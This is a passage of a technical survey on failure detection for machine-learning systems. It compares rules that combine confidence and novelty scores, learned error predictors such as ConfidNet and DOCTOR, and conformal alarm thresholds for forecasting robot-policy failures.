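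This is Chow's rule when c_out = 0. When c_in + c_out = 1, errors on familiar inputs carry no penalty and only the density ratio matters. Otherwise the two terms add up, so moderate doubt and moderate novelty together can justify a refusal that neither would alone.

In the earlier example with two bell curves, Chow's rule refused only x = 0 and the novelty rule refused only x = 6. Suppose that a wrong answer and an accepted unfamiliar input each carry a penalty of 1, that refusing a familiar input carries a penalty of 0.2, and that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar. The system should then refuse when the chance of error plus 0.0101 times the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar input density exceeds 0.2.

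| x | Chance of error | Novelty term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.51 | refuse |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | accept |
| 4 | almost 0 | 0.019 | 0.019 | accept |
| 6 | almost 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | refuse |

### Why confidence alone can fail

Narasimhan and colleagues show with an example that Chow's rule can be arbitrarily bad at spotting a new class. Suppose there are ten classes and the training data contain nine of them. If an image is equally likely to belong to each of the nine known classes, a perfect classifier for those nine gives each a probability of 1/9, whether the tenth class has a probability of 1% or 99%. Any threshold on softmax therefore leads to the same decision in both cases, even though the image almost certainly belongs to the new class in only one of them.

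A classifier can be highly confident about an input from a class it has never seen. If an image is a cat with probability 9.5%, a dog with 0.5% and a frog with 90%, a classifier that knows only cats and dogs should answer "cat" with 95% confidence, because it divides by the total probability of the known classes, which is only 10%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best rule for finding the new class refuses to answer when the softmax value is too high compared with the leading class's true probability, whereas Chow's rule refuses when the softmax value is too low.

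### The plug-in rule

The exact rule needs two quantities that nobody knows, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace them with estimates. Let s_sc be a confidence score such as the softmax baseline, and s_ood an estimate of p(x|in)/p(x|out). Their plug-in rule refuses when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,s_{\text{sc}}(x) - \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}(x)} < 1-2c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$$

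This rule is the optimal rule rearranged. They prove that its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the two estimates.

The weak point is s_ood. Most novelty scores only rank inputs, while the rule needs an actual ratio of densities. Narasimhan and colleagues offer a way to learn the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use, which mix familiar and unfamiliar ones. They train an extra output to tell this mixture from the labelled training data, which yields an estimate of p(x|mix)/p(x|in). If a share π of the mixture is familiar, then

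$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})} = \frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{mix})}{p(x \mid \text{in})} - \pi\right)$$

An input that cannot be OOD has a ratio of exactly π on the right, so a few such inputs are enough to determine π. If π is 0.9 and another input has a ratio of 1.4, that input's OOD density is (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5 times its in-distribution density.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a simpler combination called SIRC, for Softmax Information Retaining Combination. S₁ is a softmax-based confidence score with maximum S₁ᵐᵃˣ, and S₂ is a score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs:

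$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\,\big(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\big)$$

They set *a* to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of the training data and *b* to one divided by the standard deviation. For ordinary inputs the exponential is close to zero, so C ranks them almost exactly as softmax does. The exponential grows quickly once S₂ falls below the normal range.

If an image has a softmax value of 0.90 and an average S₂, the exponential is e⁻³, or 0.05, and C is −0.105. If its S₂ is instead five standard deviations below average, the exponential is e², or 7.4, and C is −0.84. An image with an average S₂ would need a softmax value of only 0.20 to rank that low. Raising S₂ from average to one standard deviation above average has the same effect as raising softmax from 0.90 to 0.903.

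Multiplication has the drawback that a confidently misclassified image passes unless S₂ is extremely low. If the second image had a softmax value of 0.9999, for example, its C would be −0.0008, and it would rank with ordinary images whose softmax value is 0.9992. The plug-in rule adds its novelty term instead, so strong evidence of novelty can cause refusal at any confidence.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with two choices of S₂, the sum of the absolute feature values and a residual score, which is high when little of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Neither score alone distinguished errors on familiar images from correct answers, with AUROCs near 50%. Combining either with softmax lowered the AUROC for detecting these errors by less than 0.2 points. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correctly classified familiar images, adding the residual score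 reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 43% to 35%, averaged over nine collections. Most of the gain came from images such as random noise (57% to 11%) and textures (37% to 20%). For classes similar to the 200 known ones, the share stayed at 60%.

SIRC also lost little when its novelty score was poor. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score was worse than chance, yet SIRC accepted 27% of the frames, about as many as softmax alone. ViM, a novelty score that adds the residual to the energy score, accepted 45%, while energy alone accepted 14%.

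The plug-in rule can produce larger gains but also larger losses. Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar test images. They used a form of AURC that weights accepting an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as accepting a misclassified familiar one.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax baseline | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, feature size |
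|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 | 0.223 |
| Scenes | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.286 |
| Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 | 0.241 |

With the residual score, the plug-in rule was the best method on house numbers and by far the worst on textures. The residual score separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 96%, but textures with only 43%. SIRC used the same score and performed close to softmax on textures. On ImageNet, the plug-in rule did worse than softmax on all eight unfamiliar collections with the feature-size score, but better on five of them with the residual score.

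The version that learned the density ratio did well when the unlabelled mixture contained the right kind of outlier. When textures made up a tenth of the mixture, it cut the loss on textures from 0.402 to 0.218. When the mixture contained random internet photographs instead, the off-the-shelf scores often beat it.

### Two thresholds

A system can also set a separate threshold for each score and accept an input only if it passes both. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) did this for a classifier of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The novelty detector alone kept accuracy at about 81% whether or not the data included unfamiliar recordings, but did not raise it. The softmax confidence score alone raised accuracy on familiar recordings but gave little protection against unfamiliar ones. Using both scores gave the highest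 accuracy, with or without unfamiliar recordings.

Li, Sha and colleagues call this double scoring, and their work is the source of DS-F1 and DS-AURC, the joint measures on which ordinary training beat CutMix. DS-F1 combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar inputs, and at one pair of thresholds the system accepts 700 familiar inputs that it classifies correctly, 60 that it misclassifies and 40 inputs from new classes. Precision is 700/800 and recall is 700/1,000, so F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, is 78%. DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest selective risk among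 them at each coverage and averages the results over the whole range of coverages.

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that adding a second score can never make either measure worse. A novelty threshold that accepts everything leaves the softmax threshold to act alone, so the best pair of thresholds is at least as good as the best single threshold. But this guarantee comes from how the measures are computed. Both use thresholds chosen with the test labels, and DS-AURC uses a new pair at every coverage, so even a random second score could appear to help a little.

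The comparison uses OpenOOD, a benchmark that sorts unfamiliar images into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the near images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000, with softmax as the confidence score throughout.

| Novelty score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
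|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax only) | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |
| Gram (feature correlations) | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |

The best score in each column improved on softmax by 15% and 21% for far images, but by only 3% and 6% for near ones. On CIFAR-100, DS-F1 for near images rose from 67.4% to 67.7% at best, while a flawless monitor would have reached 87%.

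Gram had the worst AURC of all the scores on both kinds of CIFAR-100 test when used alone, but it was the most useful score to combine with softmax on far images. A team that chose its second score by comparing how well each score worked alone would have rejected Gram.

Li, Sha and colleagues also reran SIRC and the plug-in rule as single scores. SIRC lowered AURC by 1% to 5% on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse than softmax on ImageNet. The plug-in rule with the feature-size score gave almost exactly the same result as softmax on CIFAR-100, where Narasimhan and colleagues had found a large gain. This may be because the networks and settings differed and the rule is sensitive to the scale of its novelty score.

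Choosing the thresholds in advance is harder than the measures suggest. Li, Sha and colleagues selected them with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, then tested on handwritten digits. Double scoring reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. Tuning the thresholds on the digits would have raised this to 31.9%, almost six points higher.

### What better training adds

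Li, Sha and colleagues also changed the network, using a training recipe called SURE+. It revises SURE, an earlier recipe for predicting errors on familiar images. SURE+ trains on blends of two images with their labels, and on images mixed with texture patterns, using an optimiser that searches for flat minima. It replaces the network's final parameters with a running average, then makes one more pass over the training data to recompute the statistics that normalise each layer. In one ablation, the running average raised DS-AURC on far images from 352 to 420 without the extra pass, but only to 356 with it.

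On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it lowered DS-AURC from 202 to 173 on near images and from 368 to 314 on far ones. The near result is better than adding any second score achieved on the ordinary network, and the far result equals the best of those. Some of this improvement comes from the higher accuracy, since a network that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to catch. Adding a second score to SURE+ still helped, mainly on far images, where nearest neighbours lowered DS-AURC from 314 to 253. On near images, the best second score, ReAct, lowered it only from 173 to 169.

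The advantage was less consistent for a large transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. With the Mahalanobis distance as the second score, SURE+ and ordinary training both scored 155 on near images, while training with texture mixing alone scored 140.

### Blind spots that both scores share

In their position paper on OOD detection, Li and colleagues argue that combining feature-based and logit-based scores doesn't help when a new class and a known one share the same features, as dogs and cats did in their small network. The network computes its logits from its features, so no combination of the two scores can distinguish the classes.

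In the near results, SIRC's 60% on classes similar to the known ones and the 3% gain on CIFAR-100 are about what one would expect if both scores miss the same images. The far results show that the objection doesn't always hold, because noise and textures change the features in ways that the softmax score doesn't reflect.

Combining scores can also create a new blind spot, as the plug-in rule's result on textures shows. Using two thresholds has a different drawback. The system refuses whatever either score flags, so if each score wrongly refuses 5% of right answers, together they refuse between 5% and 10%. The novelty and confidence roles are also not interchangeable. When Li, Sha and colleagues used ViM as the confidence score, DS-F1 on near images fell from 67% to 47%, even with softmax as the novelty score.

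### Costs and shares that nobody knows

All of these comparisons depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs and the penalty for accepting one. Xia and Bouganis varied both. Softmax alone was the best method when errors on familiar inputs made up most of the risk. Other methods overtook it as unfamiliar inputs became more common or were penalized more heavily, at a point that depended on the kind of image. For unfamiliar images close to the training classes, energy and ViM never overtook it. SIRC, using softmax entropy and the residual, did worse than softmax only when errors on familiar inputs made up most of the risk.

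Raising the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar image increases both the benefit of a good novelty score and the harm from a bad one. In Narasimhan and colleagues' tests, when that penalty equalled the penalty for an error on a familiar image, the plug-in rule with the residual score did 13% better than softmax on house numbers and 15% worse on textures. When the penalty was nine times as large, the rule did 47% better on house numbers and 52% worse on textures.

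A deployer can choose, at least in principle, how heavily to weight each kind of error, but as Xia and Bouganis point out, nobody controls the share of unfamiliar inputs, and it is usually unknown. In the bell-curve example, the rule refuses inputs beyond about ±5.0 if 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and beyond ±4.0 if 10% are. If a deployer assumes 10% when the true share is 1%, the rule refuses the outermost 2.3% of familiar inputs instead of the outermost 0.15%, even though nearly all of them are correctly classified.

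Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also offer a version in which the deployer sets a budget for refusals, such as the number of cases staff can check, and the method searches for constants that fit it. This version still needs an estimate of the share of familiar inputs, which can be obtained from the unlabelled mixture. However, the budget stays fixed when the mix changes. If the system may refuse 10% of its inputs and 20% of them come from new classes, it must accept at least half of the new-class inputs, however good its scores are.

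## Predictors trained on a model's own mistakes

A combined score assumes that errors occur where confidence is low or inputs are unfamiliar. An error predictor instead learns from the model's actual errors. Engineers run the finished model on examples with known answers and give each output a failure label, 1 for wrong and 0 for right. They then train a second model, the error predictor, to predict this label from the input or from the first model's internal features. Once the system is in use, the predictor estimates how likely each output is to be wrong without needing the correct answer. It is therefore trained on the same kind of label that Jaeger and colleagues would use to evaluate it.

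### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, replace the mark with a more detailed target. They object that the softmax baseline always reports the largest probability, so a wrong answer can easily get a high score. Their target is the true-class probability (TCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer y:

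$$\text{TCP}(x, y) = \hat p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture 65% for cat, 34% for dog and 1% for frog. Its softmax confidence is 65% whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. The true class probability (TCP) is 65% if it shows a cat and 34% if it shows a dog.

A true class probability (TCP) above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2. With K classes, a TCP below 1/K guarantees that the answer is wrong, because some other class must have more than 1/K. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. With ten classes, an output with a TCP of 40% is right if the runner-up has 30% and wrong if another class has 50%. On CIFAR-10, very few outputs fell into the range where right and wrong answers overlap, perhaps because networks tend to be overconfident and so assign the correct class a probability near 0 or 1.

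The TCP separates errors so well partly because it uses the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't have. ConfidNet is a network that learns to predict it:

1. Train the classifier as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run it on labelled images and record the TCP of each.
3. Attach five new layers to the classifier's last feature layer, ending in a number between 0 and 1. Train them to minimise the average squared difference between that number and the TCP.
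4. Copy the classifier's feature layers and train the copy together with the new layers, at a lower learning rate and without dropout. The frozen original still gives the answers.

Step 4 raised average precision for detecting errors on CIFAR-100 from 72.7% to 73.7%, but it roughly doubles the computation because every image passes through two sets of feature layers.

In one example, the classifier misread one photograph of a house number with a softmax confidence of 60% and read another correctly with 82%. Monte Carlo dropout gave both the same entropy, about 0.79. ConfidNet gave the wrong answer a confidence of 0.45 and the right one 0.89.

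Corbière and colleagues also tried to predict the 0-or-1 mark directly. On CIFAR-10 this gave an average precision of 48.0%, compared with 49.9% for the TCP. They attribute the difference to the TCP carrying more information about each example. A wrong answer with a TCP of 45% was much closer to being right than one with 0.1%, but both have the mark 1. The extra detail matters most when there are few errors to learn from.

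### Predicting the loss

The usual classification loss is −log(TCP), where TCP is the probability the model gives to the true class, so an error predictor can be trained to predict the loss instead. A TCP of 50% corresponds to a loss of 0.69 and a TCP of 1% to a loss of 4.6. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) attaches a small loss prediction module to a network and trains the two together. The module reads several intermediate layers, so it can use information that later layers discard, while ConfidNet's new layers read only the last feature layer. Making the module deeper or wider changed little.

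The loss-prediction module was designed for active learning. According to *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020), the module learns from the true losses on labelled data, and people then label the new inputs with the highest predicted losses. A monitor could refuse those inputs instead of sending them for labelling.

One complication is that the losses shrink as the network improves, so the module would be chasing a moving target. *Loss-based Sequential Learning for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022) therefore trains it only to put pairs of examples in the right order. If l₁ > l₂ are the true losses and l̂₁ and l̂₂ the predicted ones, the penalty is

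$$\max\big(0,\; \Delta - (\hat l_1 - \hat l_2)\big)$$

where Δ is a margin. With Δ = 1 and predictions of 0.8 and 0.6, the order is right but the gap is only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8. The penalty stays the same if both true losses later fall to a tenth of their size.

### DOCTOR

Other methods estimate the chance of error without any examples of errors. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, argue that a good classifier makes too few mistakes to train a reliable second model. Their statistic uses all the softmax probabilities:

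$$\hat g(x) = \sum_k \hat p(k \mid x)^2, \qquad \text{refuse when } \frac{1-\hat g(x)}{\hat g(x)} > \gamma$$

ĝ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities match. If the classifier gives one label 60% and another 40%, ĝ is 0.52. If it gives one label 60% and four others 10% each, ĝ is 0.40, so DOCTOR rates the second input as more doubtful, while the softmax baseline scores both the same.

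DOCTOR and ConfidNet are closely related. A predictor trained on squared error learns the average TCP for each kind of input, which is the sum over classes of the true probability times the classifier's probability. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, that sum would be ĝ, and a perfect ConfidNet would output what DOCTOR computes without training. The two methods would then be slightly worse than the softmax baseline, because both inputs in the example have a 40% chance of error. Training can help only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong, because there the marks supply information that the probabilities lack.

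On images, DOCTOR and the softmax baseline detected errors almost equally well when they used only the classifier's outputs. Their AUROCs were 94.0% and 93.8% on CIFAR-10, and 87.0% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100. DOCTOR did better on Amazon fashion reviews, with 89.7% against 87.4%, but part of that gap may be an artefact. A second version of DOCTOR uses only the largest probability, so it ranks inputs exactly as the baseline does and should have the same AUROC. But it scored 89.7% on the reviews and 68.5% on CIFAR-10. Its differences from the baseline can only come from the calculation, for example from rounding or the set of thresholds tried.

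A tiny change to each pixel, computed from the gradient of the statistic, helped more. At a threshold that caught 95% of the errors on CIFAR-10, it cut the share of correct answers rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%. But Granese and colleagues had no separate validation data and reported the settings that worked well on average across their test sets, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

They also prove a limit on every failure detector, trained or not. The share of right answers it refuses plus the share of errors it misses is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right and the distribution of those it gets wrong. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the monitor that minimizes this sum refuses inputs between about −0.94 and 0.94. It catches 93% of the errors and refuses 12% of the right answers, and no amount of training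 data would bring the sum of the two failure rates below about 0.20.

### Trust Score

Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the distance-based score that Bernhardt and colleagues tested on medical images. It divides an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class.

The score is the input's distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. If the classifier answers "cat" and the nearest cats are at distance 2 and the nearest other class is at distance 6, the score is 3. If the nearest other class is at distance 1, the score is 0.5, and the input is closer to that class than to the cats. The score does not measure novelty, because an input at distance 20 from the cats and 60 from the nearest other class also scores 3, though it is much farther from all the training data.

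In tests by Corbière and colleagues, the method did better than the softmax baseline on simple images and worse on complex ones. Its average precision for errors was 52% against the baseline's 38% with a small network on handwritten digits, 38% against 45% on CIFAR-10, and 20% against 49% on road scenes, where the classifier labels every pixel. On road scenes, however, the search was so slow that they could compare pixels with only a small sample of the training data. They also suspect that distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions.

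### The shortage of mistakes

One of Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. An error predictor trained on that full set would have about one error to learn from in every 400 examples. Those errors are also probably unusual, because a network that has fitted nearly all its training images tends to fail on mislabelled or very odd ones.

The obvious remedy is to hold some labelled images back from the classifier's training and train the error predictor on those. Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet trained on the classifier's own training images with a version trained on a held-out tenth. The table gives each version's average precision in detecting errors.

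| Images | Training images | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| House numbers | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 73.9% |

Holding data back helped only on CIFAR-100, and only slightly. The number of errors available for training the predictor explains much of this. A digit classifier that is wrong on 2% of all images makes 1,080 errors on 54,000 training images and 120 on 6,000 held-out ones. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 96% accurate on its training images and 66% accurate on held-out ones, so it made about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors. Holding back more images would supply more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

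Other remedies change how the classifier trains so that its ordinary softmax confidence better separates errors from correct predictions. CRL records how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far, and trains it to be less confident about images with a worse record. OpenMix trains with outlier images from other classes. Zhu and colleagues compared both with their own flat-minima method on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. AURC values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

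| Training | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 90.1% | 9.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.8% | 90.0% | 10.1 |
| OpenMix | 94.9% | 92.1% | 6.3 |
| CRL | 93.6% | 93.6% | 6.6 |
| Flat minima | 94.4% | 94.1% | 5.3 |

Outlier exposure and OpenMix both use outliers, but only OpenMix was designed to improve error detection and does so. CRL did less well when some classes had a hundredth as many images as others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network learns rare classes poorly, so even its correct answers on them have low confidence and look like errors.

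Their flat-minima method combines two techniques. At each training step, the first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. The second averages the parameters from many points late in training. The method also counters an effect they call reliable overfitting, in which accuracy on test images keeps rising in the last phase of ordinary training while the AUROC for errors falls. Stopping early would avoid the fall but give lower accuracy. With flat minima, both kept improving to the end of training.

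On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.2% for the softmax baseline, 92.1% for ConfidNet and 92.3% for a version of ConfidNet trained on simulated splits into training and test data. Training for flat minima reached 93.6% without a second model. The comparison somewhat favours flat minima, since that training changes which errors the classifier makes, whereas ConfidNet leaves the classifier unchanged.

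As a further remedy, Corbière and colleagues suggest damaging labelled images until the classifier makes errors on them. This also exposes the predictor to shifted inputs, but only of the kinds that someone thought to simulate.

### Whether learned predictors survive a shift

An error predictor is itself a learned model, so a change in the inputs can cause it to make mistakes too. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, ConfidNet's results varied widely across datasets. The approaches below are meant to prepare the predictor for such changes.

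*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies a model that answers questions about a passage of text and is expected to receive a mixture of familiar questions and questions from unknown sources. The researchers held back a few familiar examples, added examples from one known source that was unfamiliar to the model, and trained an error predictor on both. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its seven inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the model's five highest softmax probabilities.

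The choice of inputs to the predictor matters. Suppose answers with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time on familiar questions and 70% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A predictor given only the confidence would score all these answers the same. If unfamiliar passages tend to be longer, adding passage length as an input lets the predictor rank the less reliable answers lower. To measure what the unfamiliar examples contribute, Kamath and colleagues also trained the predictor on familiar data alone. The forest can be retrained quickly when new examples arrive, much faster than the question-answering model.

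In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) use a small neural network as the selector. Its inputs are the classifier's probabilities, the predicted class and four novelty scores, which measure how unusual the input's features are, for example by their average distance to the nearest training examples. To simulate shifts, they apply random combinations of changes, such as rotation and altered contrast, to whole sets of labelled images. At each training step, they test the selector on 32 altered sets and train it on the four where it does worst.

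Unlike an error predictor, the selector is meant to accept inputs on which the model's reported probability is accurate. If a patient's risk of lung cancer is 30% and the model reports 30%, the selector should accept the case, even though the answer "no cancer" will be wrong for three such patients in ten. If the model reports the right risk for scans from one machine but understates it by 20 percentage points for scans from another, the selector should learn to refuse the second machine's scans, whatever risk the model reports.

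Fisch and colleagues tested the selector on 15 kinds of image damage absent from its training, and on 1,337 lung scans from a hospital outside the training data. Averaged over acceptance rates, it lowered the calibration error on accepted inputs by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as accepting the most confident answers. When some novelty scores were used alone, refusing the most unusual inputs could leave the accepted ones worse calibrated than refusing nothing. The selector also used these kinds of score as inputs, so novelty may be more useful once a model has learned when it matters. The lung results varied more because that task had far less training and test data. Its simulated shifts were also weak, since they only changed how many scans came from each hospital. The tests do not show how well the selector catches wrong answers.

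A third approach uses unlabelled data from the new source. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes from a video game and then applied it to photographs of real streets. Because they had correct labels for training ConfidNet only on the game scenes, they added a second network that classifies a scene as game or real from its map of confidence values, and trained ConfidNet to produce maps that this network misclassifies. They then retrained the pixel classifier, using its high-confidence answers on real streets as labels. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 47.6% with the plain ConfidNet and 49.0% with the added network.

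Training the two sets of maps to look alike also makes monitoring harder. If the classifier is worse on real streets, its confidence should be lower there, and this training tends to shrink that difference.

The safest labels for training a loss predictor come from the new data. *Loss-based Sequential Learning for Active Domain Adaptation* has people label some examples from the new source and trains the predictor on those.

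Recent results on image models fit this pattern. Kalita and Singh's trained detector gained almost nothing on a kind of damage that wasn't in its training data, while the learned methods in *ViLU* generally beat CLIP's plain probability. DOCTOR, which requires no training, still performed well when new classes appeared. On CIFAR-10 mixed with scene photographs, its AUROC was 95.4% when scenes made up one in five of the inputs it should refuse, and 95.6% when they made up half. The energy score's AUROC was 92.4% and 93.6% on the same mixtures.

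### What each kind of monitor can know

A learned predictor can find errors that have nothing to do with novelty. Neither novelty nor softmax confidence flagged the errors of the classifier that learned to call coyotes wolves. An error predictor trained on a few hundred correctly labeled photographs would learn that "wolf" is often wrong when the features look like a coyote's. It would not learn this if the labels came from the annotators who labeled the training data, because every coyote called a wolf would then be marked correct. It would also fail to learn this if the layer it reads gave wolves and coyotes the same features, which is a reason to read earlier layers or retrain a copy of the network.

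An error predictor learns only from inputs that have been marked. In the earlier brightness example, the plain rule and the rule that reverses for bright pictures are both always right on dark ones, so every mark is 0, and an error predictor trained on them would have no basis for predicting errors on bright pictures from either rule. A novelty score flags the bright pictures whichever rule is in use, so the alarm is false for the plain rule and correct for the one that reverses. In both cases, the flag shows that no mark covers these pictures, so the predictor's low estimate of error has no evidence behind it.

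Labels that mark a model's outputs as right or wrong are also specific to that model. After retraining, the old labels may be wrong and engineers have to collect new ones, while a novelty score computed directly from the images still works. Labels for robot policies are even harder to collect, because a whole rollout may yield only one.

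## Forecasting the failure of robot policies

For a robot policy, the failure label applies to a whole rollout, which may contain hundreds of actions. A useful monitor has to predict that label while the robot is still moving.

### One label for a whole attempt

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses scoring rules that most later studies share. At every step, the monitor labels the rollout so far "ok" or "failure". A single "failure" label at any step counts as a catch if the policy goes on to fail and as a false alarm if it succeeds. For a caught failure, the detection time is the time of the first such label. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes with no false alarm, so 50% is no better than chance.

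Under these rules, false alarms add up quickly. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would wrongly stop about 40% of successful 50-step rollouts.

The policy's own errors also compound, because each action changes what the policy sees next. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists compounding errors among the main problems for deployed robots, along with distribution shift and the open-ended variety of situations that robots meet.

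But a strange observation doesn't always lead to failure. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a person pulled a towel out of place after the robot had made its first fold. The robot could still finish the job because some demonstrations included such recoveries. Failures also happen in ordinary scenes. In a simple task, placing a square on a peg, one policy dropped the square early in some rollouts and late in others, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up.

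Agia and colleagues' box-closing task has both kinds of mismatch. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar box sizes and 41% with unfamiliar ones. At those rates, over 100 rollouts of each kind, an alarm that detected novelty perfectly would catch 59 of the 68 failures, but 41 of its 100 alarms would stop a rollout that would have succeeded.

### Early monitors for cars and robots

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019) presents SelfOracle, a tool meant to predict when a simulated car will crash or leave the road. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. After training on ordinary driving images, the autoencoder rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error works as a novelty score. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to these errors and tracks them over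 time.

The SelfOracle study added night, rain and snow to a driving simulator and collected 765 labelled episodes of crashes and departures from the road. SelfOracle had a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, and its area under the precision-recall curve was about twice that of an earlier method for checking input images. The 1% rate does not cover snow, so we can't tell from it how often SelfOracle would stop a car that was driving well there.

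*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies the main criticism of SelfOracle, that its only link to the network that steers the car is their shared training images.

The detector in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) raises an alarm only at shifts that make the robot perform worse at its task. A simple test of this kind would compare the failures in a new environment with the highest failure rate that engineers expect. If a drone should crash on at most 10% of flights, the chance of six or more crashes in 20 flights is at most about 1%, so six crashes would be good evidence that the environment has become harder. One crash in 20 flights through fog would raise no alarm, however unfamiliar the images. Because this test needs the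 outcomes of finished flights, it can detect a harder environment but can't predict whether the current flight will fail.

### Thresholds calibrated on successful rollouts

Most newer monitors update a score at each step of a rollout, and their designers usually set the alarm threshold without using data from failures. They collect successful rollouts under familiar conditions, record the highest score in each, and put the threshold near the top of those values. This applies conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past scores to set limits with a guaranteed error rate.

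The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as N calibration rollouts, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore use the k-th smallest calibration value as the threshold, where

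$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and α is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 50 rollouts and α = 5%, k is 49, and a new success exceeds the threshold with a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. With only ten rollouts, even the highest value guarantees no better than 1/11, or 9%. Agia and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts in their real-robot test.

The guarantee limits false alarms only for successful runs under the calibration conditions. It does not limit the share of failures that the monitor misses, because no failures went into the calculation. It also does not limit false alarms when the robot succeeds in an unfamiliar setting, where novelty scores have the most trouble.

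A constant threshold has another weakness. Suppose the score is normally about 2 while the arm reaches for an object and about 8 while it grips. A constant threshold must be above 8, so a score of 5 during the reach raises no alarm. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time,

$$\eta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

where μ_t is the average score of successful rollouts at time t, and conformal prediction sets the margin h_t so that a chosen share of successful rollouts stays below the line from start to finish. Lee and Har prefer a constant threshold because an unfamiliar setting can slow the robot down. A robot that grips five seconds late would then have its gripping score compared with the limit for a different stage of the task.

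### Density scores and dropped objects

FAIL-Detect, a monitor by Xu and colleagues, combines this moving threshold with a score that requires only successful examples. They compared nine scores, and two performed best.

The flow-based density score comes from a network trained to gradually transform observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the noise vector Z that the network produces from an observation. If Z has 100 entries and the observation is familiar, the score should be about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An observation that scores 200 is therefore very unlike those from successful runs. Measuring density in the noise space avoids a quantity that is hard to estimate when observations have many dimensions.

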